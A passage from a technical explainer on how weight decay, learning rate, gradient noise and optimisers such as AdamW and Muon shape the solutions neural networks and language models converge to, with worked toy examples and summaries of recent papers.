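| 0.6 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

At η = 0.6 the starting point is already too sharp, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.09 before it falls.

Once the model has fitted the example, r is zero, so the step size no longer has an effect here. Weight decay continues to act and leaves an error of order λ, so η²r² is tiny compared with the decay's contribution of 2ηλ. Very weak decay therefore eventually moves the weights to (1, 1) in every row of the table.

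Large steps and weight decay favour the same solutions here only because sharpness and squared norm are the same. In a linear model, every interpolating solution has the same sharpness, so the step size, unlike weight decay, does not favour any of them.

In the earlier model f(x) = θ₁(1 + θ₂)x, large steps and weight decay favor different solutions. The sharpness on the zero-loss set is θ₁² + (1 + θ₂)², which is 2 at (1, 0) and 2.43 at the minimum-norm solution, (0.72, 0.38). At η = 0.9 the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, is about 2.22, so gradient descent without decay can settle at (1, 0) but not at the minimum-norm solution.

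### A modified loss for small steps

If the steps are small enough, gradient descent closely follows the gradient flow of a slightly different loss. To find this loss, let g be the gradient of F_λ and H its matrix of second derivatives. In a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

−ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

plus terms of order η³. The second term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg and lacks this term.

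The vector Hg is the gradient of ½‖g‖². Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss therefore adds −(η²/2)Hg to the movement of the flow, which cancels the extra term. This is how Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that gradient descent follows the flow of

F_λ + (η/4)‖∇F_λ‖²

more closely than the flow of F_λ. The error in one step falls from order η² to order η³. Their theorem covers any sufficiently smooth loss, so it makes no difference whether the loss includes a decay penalty. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) derives the same correction and extends the method, known as backward-error analysis, to minibatches.

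In the model f(x) = uvx without decay, the modified loss is

F · (1 + (η/2)(u² + v²)).

The correction acts like a penalty on the squared norm that weakens as the error shrinks and vanishes once the model fits the example. Barrett and Dherin used this model as their first test and found that larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller norms.

From (2, 0) at η = 0.1, the modified flow ends at a squared norm of 4.44, about two thirds of the way from the plain flow's 4.47 to gradient descent's 4.42. At η = 0.5, the modified flow ends at 4.36, but gradient descent is unstable there and ends at 2.61. The modified flow cannot predict this, because every minimum of the original loss is also a minimum of the modified loss. A flow approaches a minimum smoothly from one side, whereas gradient descent with large steps jumps back and forth across it.

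Barrett and Dherin give a condition for the approximation to hold. If the size of the gradient is at most M within distance R of the starting point, the learning rate must be below a constant multiple of R/M. The loss must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.

They argue from their experiments that this range overlaps substantially with the learning rates people use. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found the correction less useful. In their networks, it improved only slightly on plain gradient flow while training was stable, and it failed once training became unstable, when most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arose. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the correction as a known answer for testing a method that infers hidden penalties from the observed weight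 updates.

The correction matters even less during the slow drift that weak decay causes, because the gradient of F_λ is then of order λ and the correction is of order ηλ². So as long as training is stable, finite steps can change where on the zero-loss set the drift begins, but they hardly change its direction.

### Training at the edge of stability

Neural networks often don't stay in the stable range. In 2021 Cohen and others reported that the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, and nobody has yet explained why.

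Cohen and colleagues illustrate what happens next with a vision transformer, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit of 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and the loss rose. But training did not diverge. The sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, and the swings died down. This cycle repeated with variations, so the sharpness stayed near 2/η while the loss fell in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability.

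A quadratic approximation cannot explain the drop, because its sharpness is constant. The explanation, which Cohen and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Damian and others, needs one more term. Let e be the unit vector along the sharpest direction and x the current displacement in that direction. The gradient is then approximately

∇F(θ + xe) ≈ ∇F(θ) + xSe + ½x²∇S(θ),

where S is the sharpness and ∇S its gradient with respect to the weights. The term xSe changes sign with x and drives the swings. The last term has the same sign on both sides, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The effect grows with the square of the displacement, so large swings quickly bring the sharpness down.

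### The central flow

The swings are often chaotic, especially when several eigenvalues reach 2/η at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only the average path. Over many swings, x averages to zero, but x² has a positive average a. The averaged weights then follow

dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) − (a/2)∇S(θ).

The value of a follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Setting its rate of change to zero gives

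a = −2(∇S·∇F)/‖∇S‖².

Substituting this into the equation removes the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness. The weights therefore move along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Where the loss gradient would lower the sharpness, the number a is zero and the weights follow ordinary gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues call the result the central flow. When several directions are unstable, they replace the number a with a matrix, which similar conditions determine uniquely.

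Raising the learning rate thus speeds up training and shrinks the region of weight space that training can use.

Cohen and colleagues tested the theory by running gradient descent and the central flow from the same starting weights. They used six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, on part of CIFAR-10 or on a synthetic sorting task. The two paths generally stayed close in weight space, while ordinary gradient flow moved far from gradient descent and learned a different function. The central flow also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed training loss. The theory has no free parameters to fit to the observed path, so these tests are demanding.

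The derivation is not a proof, however, and the experiments used small networks, full batches and no momentum. The central flow was less accurate at larger learning rates, with cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification), and with ReLUs instead of smooth activations. Most theorems about representation cost describe ReLU networks.

The derivation makes no assumption about what the loss contains, so it should also apply with weight decay. For example, suppose the model f(x) = θ₁(1 + θ₂)x is trained with η = 0.9 and very weak decay, starting near (1, 0). The decay moves the parameters towards (0.72, 0.38), which would raise the sharpness from 2 to 2.43. The central flow stops at about (0.79, 0.26), where the sharpness reaches its limit of 2/η ≈ 2.22.

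Under gradient descent, the weights keep oscillating around that point. At λ = 0.001, the effects of the decay and the oscillation balance when the output on the training example alternates between about 0.97 and 1.03. The squared norm stays at about 0.70, slightly above the minimum of 0.67. A finite learning rate can therefore keep weight decay from reaching the minimum-norm solution, even though that solution is nearly a stationary point of F_λ.

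### What large steps imply for the learned function

A limit on sharpness is a statement about weights, but for some networks it also limits the function. Qiao and colleagues study a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, trained without weight decay. If such a network fits its data exactly, the matrix of second derivatives is the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples. A 2021 result by Mulayoff and others shows that its largest eigenvalue is at least

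1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx,

where g depends only on the training inputs. At a stable solution this eigenvalue is at most 2/η, so the integral is at most 1/η − ½. Qiao and colleagues extend the bound to networks that don't fit the data exactly:

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max√(2F).

Here F is the training loss, and the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

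The integral resembles the representation cost ∫|f″|, so large steps and weight decay both discourage bends. But the weight g shrinks towards the ends of the data. For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8, so a kink at 0.8 adds about a hundredth as much to the integral as the same kink at 0. Weight decay penalizes both kinks equally if it leaves out the biases, and penalizes the outer kink more if it includes them. Large steps therefore hardly restrict the function near the edge of the data, while weight decay still does.

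The bound is also only an upper limit, and for an exact fit at η = 0.5 it allows the slope to change by a total of about 11 near x = 0. Weight decay would keep reducing the bends below that limit for as long as the fit allowed. If we combine weight decay with a finite learning rate, the decay adds λ to the sharpness of F_λ, so the right-hand side of the bound falls by λ/2, which is negligible when λ is small.

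The bound matters most when the labels are noisy. Suppose the true function is zero, the n inputs are evenly spaced, and each label is random noise with standard deviation σ. Fitting every label requires a very jagged function, and Qiao and colleagues prove that its weighted integral is, with high probability, at least of order σn². An interpolating solution can therefore be stable only if η is at most of order 1/n², so doubling the number of examples cuts the highest usable learning rate to about a quarter.

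With noisy labels and a realistic learning rate, gradient descent may never settle on the zero-loss set, but the theory of very weak decay assumes that training first fits the data exactly and then drifts.

Not fitting the noise can improve predictions. Qiao and colleagues prove that if the training loss is below that of the true function, the squared error away from the edges falls roughly like n^(−4/5). They do not prove that gradient descent reaches a training loss this low, although it did in their experiments. No method has a faster worst-case rate for functions with a bounded ∫|f″|, and kernel methods are no faster than n^(−2/3). In the experiments, larger steps gave functions with fewer kinks, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate.

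### Drift caused by noise

In minibatch training, noise in the gradient pushes the weights off the zero-loss set, and the loss pulls them back. The noise averages to zero, but the loss is steeper in some places than in others, so the pull back leaves a small average movement along the set. This movement comes from a second-order term in the gradient, which also lowers the sharpness at the edge of stability.

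Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derive this drift in the limit of small η. It is of order η² per step, so it becomes visible only after about 1/η² steps, whereas fitting the data takes on the order of 1/η steps. If η goes to zero at a fixed training time, the drift disappears, just as the drift from weight decay does when λ goes to zero first.

The direction of the drift depends on the kind of noise. For regression, Li and colleagues analyse label noise, where training adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the label at every step. The weights then drift along the zero-loss set in the direction that most quickly lowers the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, while the stability limit restricts only the largest.

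In the model f(x) = uvx, the trace on the zero-loss set is also u² + v², so label noise acts like weight decay. The noise multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − η²δ² per step, and decay multiplies it by about 1 − 2ηλ. Label noise of size δ therefore has the same effect on the drift as a decay of

λ = ηδ²/2.

With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.0005.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with coefficients cⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², in which the drift minimises a weighted sum of the absolute values |cⱼ|. If the true function uses only κ of d inputs, training from almost any starting point recovers it with a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas gradient descent in the kernel regime needs a number proportional to d. Label noise can thus move a model out of the kernel regime without weight decay.

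In these models too, the trace and the norm nearly agree. In an ordinary linear model, the trace is the same everywhere, so label noise causes no systematic drift.

Unlike label noise, ordinary minibatch noise vanishes when a network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) points out that weight decay prevents an exact fit, so some noise remains. The remaining errors are of order λ, so the noise should cause a drift of order η²λ² per step, far less than the ηλ from the decay itself. The drift should therefore come mainly from the decay, even when the decay is weak, unless the labels contain fresh noise or the network cannot fit its data.

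### One-way jumps to lower rank

Strong noise can also move the weights from one local minimum to another, which a slow drift cannot do. This is useful in deep linear networks, where gradient flow can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is too high.

Wang and Jacot study finite learning rates in matrix completion with more than two layers, where each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one randomly chosen entry. They prove that for a small enough learning rate η and weight decay λ, training can jump from a high-rank minimum to a low-rank one but has zero probability of jumping back. More precisely, for any r ≥ 1, the weights eventually enter a region around the minima of rank r or less and never leave it.

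Jumps back are impossible because, in a deep network, the loss gradient along a very small singular value is weaker than the decay. This is also why a chain of four small weights shrank to zero in an earlier example. The proof of the jump down relies on an unlikely run of samples in which the algorithm chooses entries from only r columns for long enough that the decay nearly erases the other columns.

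One experiment used a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, z) and (0.25, 1), where z was missing. The rank-one completion is z = 4. Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network, mostly with η = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1‖θ‖², which corresponds to λ = 0.2. The noise and decay at these settings were too strong for a good fit, so they started separate runs from different points along the path, with a learning rate of 0.02 and a hundredth of the decay. The network jumped to rank one around step 2,000, and only the runs that started after the jump recovered the missing entry.

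The network jumped much sooner than we would expect from the proof. At these settings, weight decay takes about 113 steps to shrink a column to a hundredth of its size. The probability of drawing only entries from the first column for 113 steps in a row is (2/3)¹¹³, or about 10⁻²⁰. The proof shows that jumps are possible, but they must usually happen in some much more likely way.

In a harder version, where the missing entry was 10, none of the five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. Wang and Jacot also alternated between phases where noise and decay were both strong and phases where both were weak. All the jumps happened in the strong phases, and the network fitted the data in the weak ones.

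These results conflict with the common approximation of stochastic gradient descent by Langevin dynamics, in which the weights can jump between any two minima in either direction and spend more time near those with lower loss. In Wang and Jacot's theorem, the rank determines which jumps are possible.

The rank bound of Galanti and colleagues also combines step size, minibatches and decay, but it is even looser for convolutional layers than for fully connected ones. It is proportional to the number of image patches to which the layer applies its weights, so the bound for 1,024 patches is 1,024 times as large as for one.

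Wang and Jacot expect their result to extend to other losses, but their proof requires the algorithm to choose each entry independently. In practice, training usually goes through all the entries in random order before repeating any, which rules out long runs of entries from the same few columns. If training continues indefinitely with the same noise and decay, the jumps eventually reduce the rank to one or zero, even when the true matrix has a higher rank, so the noisy phase has to end at the right time.

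## How far does the theory apply to networks trained in practice?

Most of the results so far assume plain gradient flow, a network whose output depends on the size of its weights, and training that continues long after the network has fitted its data. Large networks today often meet none of these conditions. Their optimisers rescale the gradient, they contain normalisation layers, and many language models train on most of their text only once.

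### Normalisation layers

A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a standard size. If it follows a linear layer with weights w, doubling w doubles the linear layer's outputs, but the normalisation cancels this, so the network computes the same function. Such weights are scale-invariant, meaning the loss depends only on their direction, u = w/‖w‖.

Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, because a movement of the same length then turns them twice as far. Gradient flow with decay therefore splits into

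d‖w‖/dt = −λ‖w‖ and du/dt = −∇F(u)/‖w‖².

In a scale-invariant layer, the norm of the weights shrinks as exp(−λt), and their direction turns faster as the norm falls. Decay changes only the speed of the turning, so the direction follows the same path as without decay and the network approaches the same function. If the norm starts at 1 and λ = 0.001, the flow with decay gets as far in 1,000 units of time as the flow without decay does in about 3,200. In 5,000 units, it gets as far as the flow without decay does in 11 million. The same holds for several scale-invariant layers if they share the same λ.

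For example, the model f(x) = (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)/‖θ‖ fits the training example x = (1, 1), y = 1 at the weights (2, 0). Without the normalisation, weak decay moved the prediction at (1, 0) to 0.5. With the normalisation, decay moves the weights along the zero-loss set straight towards zero, through (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and so on. These weights all give the same function, so the prediction at (1, 0) stays at 1.

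Representation cost also stops being informative, because arbitrarily small weights can compute any function the network can compute. Musat proves the link between weight norm and program length for a network without normalisation.

### Finite steps and the effective learning rate

With finite steps, the weights do not shrink forever. A step perpendicular to w makes w slightly longer, by Pythagoras. If g is the gradient at unit norm, one step of gradient descent with decay changes the squared norm to

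(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²/‖w‖².

When ηλ is small, the growth and the shrinkage cancel at

‖w‖⁴ = η‖g‖²/(2λ).

At this norm, each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, whatever the size of the gradient. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) derives this rate. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees, per step. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) criticises earlier accounts for assuming that training reaches this balance. If ‖g‖ stays constant, training reaches it within a few multiples of 1/(4ηλ) steps, where 1/(4ηλ) is 5,000 at these settings.

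The ratio η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate, the learning rate that would rotate weights of norm 1 equally fast. Decay keeps this rate higher than it would otherwise be, because without decay the norm keeps growing and the rate falls. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), researchers who ran experiments in 2018 and 2019 attributed most of the benefit of decay in normalised networks to this effect. Li and Arora later showed that an exponentially increasing learning rate can replace weight decay for scale-invariant weights.

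Decay can therefore still change the learned function, but only through the effects of a finite learning rate η, such as gradient noise and the limit on sharpness. If the loss reaches a minimum and the gradient vanishes, decay keeps shrinking the norm. If the sharpness at unit norm is S, then at norm ‖w‖ it is S/‖w‖². Once ‖w‖² falls below ηS/2, the sharpness exceeds the stability limit 2/η and the weights start to oscillate.

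*Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) links weight decay in normalised networks to sudden spikes in the loss. In its experiments at η = 0.03, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1, the norms of two scale-invariant hidden layers fell much more than that of the output layer, which was not scale-invariant.

### The same norm with different test errors

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether the final weight norm explains how well image networks predict. They trained ResNet-18 with different learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error.

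The penalised loss therefore did not separate the better networks from the worse ones. This is consistent with the theorems about representation cost, because normalisation makes the norm a poor measure of the function, but it shows that those theorems leave out something that matters for these networks.

On Tiny-ImageNet, settings with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the best product was about 0.005. The turning rate √(2ηλ) also depends only on this product. D'Angelo and colleagues prefer an explanation that does not need exact scale invariance. They conjecture that decay stops the classification loss from approaching zero, so the gradient noise persists and moves the network towards functions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Their measurements of that sensitivity support the conjecture.

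### Layers outside the normalisation

Few networks are scale-invariant in every layer. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that the effective learning rate cannot explain how weight decay affects layers that are not followed by normalisation. Decay also speeds up the scale-invariant layers relative to the others, which can change the whole course of training.

Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers*, analyse gradient flow when every layer except the last is normalised. The output is then ρf(x), where f uses weight matrices of norm 1 and ρ is the scale of the last layer. With squared loss and labels ±1, an exact fit requires yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1/ρ for every example. A smaller ρ therefore means a larger margin, and weak decay on the last layer favours the normalised function with the largest margin, as it does in the theory without normalisation.

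Their analysis replaces batch normalisation with a constraint on the weight matrices, and it does not prove that the flow finds the smallest possible ρ. In their experiments on two CIFAR-10 classes, the result depended strongly on the starting weights only when they trained without weight decay. However, the runs with decay also used a learning rate ten times as high.

### AdamW limits the largest weight

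Developers train many language models with AdamW. This optimiser keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates the weight by

θ ← θ − ηm/√v − ηλθ.

AdamW divides m, a running average of the gradient, by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is close to ±1 however small the gradient is. The decay is not divided by √v, so it balances this update only when the weight reaches size 1/λ. Under plain gradient descent, the weight size at which the two balance depends on the size of the gradient. AdamW therefore does not minimise the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, and the usual interpretation of decay as a Gaussian prior does not hold either.

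Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point for minimising F subject to

|θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

The learning rate must never increase, its sum over all steps must be infinite, and m must not average over a longer history of gradients than v does. In the simplest case, m/√v is exactly the sign of the gradient. Each step then moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards a corner of the cube in which no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, so weights inside the cube never leave it. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method for constrained optimisation from 1956.

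At λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, which is far above the size of most weights in a language model. If no weight reaches the bound, the KKT conditions require only that the loss gradient be zero, and every interpolating solution inside the cube satisfies them. The theorem therefore does not determine which of these solutions AdamW converges to.

AdamW can select a different solution from gradient descent, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is trained on the single example x = (2, 1), y = 1. Gradient descent with very weak decay ends at the minimum-norm solution, (0.4, 0.2). The gradient for θ₁ is always twice the gradient for θ₂, but AdamW removes this factor by dividing by √v, so both weights receive the same updates. Decay removes any initial difference between them. If AdamW converges, it ends at (⅓, ⅓), the interpolating solution whose largest weight is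 as small as possible. At the new input (1, 0), it predicts 0.33 instead of 0.40.

Xie and Li tested the bound on a two-layer transformer and a small collection of newspaper text, using the full batch and λ = 1 or 2. The largest weight stayed within the bound when the two averages covered the same number of steps, and also when v averaged over about 20 steps. With the common default of about 1,000 steps for v, the weights exceeded the bound because decay acted faster than v could adapt. Xie and Li also expect weights to stay well inside the bound when the gradient is very noisy, as it often is in language-model training.

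### Muon limits the largest singular value

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, replaces the averaged gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) proves that, for a smooth loss and suitably decreasing learning rates, Muon with weight decay converges to KKT points of the problem of minimising F with each matrix's largest singular value at most 1/λ. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that Sfyraki and Wang reached the same constraint in 2025 by treating Muon as a Frank–Wolfe method.

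This constraint does not favour low rank. A bound of 3 on the singular values allows a rank-2 matrix with singular values 3 and 3 but excludes a rank-1 matrix with singular values 4 and 0. The low-rank results for deep linear networks therefore do not apply to Muon.

### How long decay takes to act

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, values in the usual range for language models, the decay time 1/(ηλ) is about 33,000 steps. At a constant learning rate, the contribution of the starting weights would shrink to 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) cite a related interpretation by Wang and Aitchison, in which AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates and the decay helps to set how far back the average reaches.

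D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, lowering the learning rate η from 0.0006 to a tenth of that. With weight decay λ = 0.1, ηλ sums to about 1.65 over all the steps, so the contribution of the starting weights shrank to 19% of its original size. With λ = 0.3, it shrank to less than 1%.

Training runs can thus be long enough for decay to have a large effect, but the two-phase theory still fails for language models that see each text once. The theory requires the network to fit its data before it drifts, and these models are still reducing their loss when training ends. The next word also often can't be predicted from the words before it, so even the best possible model would have a loss well above zero.

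### Decay in a single pass over the data

In the GPT-2 experiments, the final training loss was lower with weight decay of λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with no decay. Training and validation losses were almost equal even without decay, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent.

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the effective learning rate, which for AdamW is approximately η/‖w‖. The norm is not squared because the size of AdamW's updates hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Decay keeps the norm small, which keeps the effective rate high. The high rate makes the loss noisier early in training but lets the model move further. When the learning rate falls near the end, the noise subsides and the model with decay overtakes the one without.

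To test this, they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay. The loss curves then coincided, but only when the computer stored numbers in 32 bits. In the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the adjusted runs diverged. In a separate test with longer texts and a learning rate of 0.001, all three 16-bit runs without decay diverged, while decay kept training stable.

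Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. In their main experiments, they gave each run a different learning-rate schedule and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the effective rate the same. They made 26 such comparisons across models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, three datasets and three optimisers. The average gap between matched loss curves was below 0.005 in every comparison, with a median of 0.0025. In one of their standard set-ups, changing only the random starting weights gave a gap of 0.011.

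They also compared a run at λ = 0.1 with one that had no decay but the same effective learning rate. The second run omitted the rescaling and changed only the learning rate, yet the average gap in training loss was just 0.0048. Ordinary decay therefore affected the training loss almost entirely through the learning rate.

Scale invariance does not fully explain this result, because transformers are only partly scale-invariant. Removing the normalisation inside the attention layers raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When Liu and colleagues also fixed the adjustable scale factors of the remaining normalisation layers, the network became closer to scale-invariant, but the gap rose to 0.018. They do not establish the mechanism, and they measured only the loss, not the functions the networks learned.

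### Repeated passes over limited data

Results from repeated training on limited data count against D'Angelo and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word) but set no limit on computation. With the usual λ = 0.1, the models overfitted. Even with the best number of passes through the data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

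They then tuned the decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each model size.

| Parameters | Peak learning rate | Passes over the data | Best λ | Decay time 1/(ηλ) at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 417 steps |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 208 steps |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 313 steps |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 313 steps |

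With these settings, larger models always did better. Extrapolating to infinite size gave a validation loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the usual recipe. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach 3.43. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the best model they trained, so the gain does not depend on the extrapolation.

Such strong decay is far from the limit in which λ goes to zero. The closest parallel is ridge regression with noisy labels, where the best λ grows with the ratio of weights to examples. The best λ also rose here as the models grew and the data stayed the same. But AdamW does not perform ridge regression, and strong decay also changes the effective learning rate. Tuning the learning rate only partly separates these effects. Training without decay at matched effective learning rates, as Liu and colleagues did, would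 show how much of the gain comes from limiting the weights.

Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several models trained from different random starts. These ensembles worked best with about half as much decay and twice as many passes as a single model. This may be because, in the linear theory, averaging many runs removes the randomness of the starting weights just as decay does, so an ensemble needs less decay.

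Kim and colleagues found no such benefit from weight decay when they continued training an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. This fits the argument in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* that decay can erase useful information in pretrained weights.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the finding about strong decay to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. The decay values tuned for ordinary language models also substantially lowered the diffusion models' validation loss.

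### Effects that the pretraining loss misses

Han and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at several decay strengths λ, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the validation loss after pretraining was lowest at λ between 0.5 and 1, depending on the model. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 140 tokens per parameter, the usual λ of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.

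The pretraining weight decay λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks was 1 for the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the one trained on 140. At 140 tokens per parameter, the model with the higher pretraining loss learned the new tasks better, so decay must have changed something about the network that pretraining loss does not measure. The experiments don't show whether a higher effective learning rate without decay would have had the same effect.

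Han and colleagues also found that decay regularises the attention matrices, and they cite work from 2024 in which decay led to low-rank attention layers. The theory offers a plausible reason, because the scores in a standard attention layer depend on a product of two weight matrices, and plain weight decay would penalise that product's nuclear norm, as in matrix completion. However, these models used AdamW, so this explanation may not fully apply to them.
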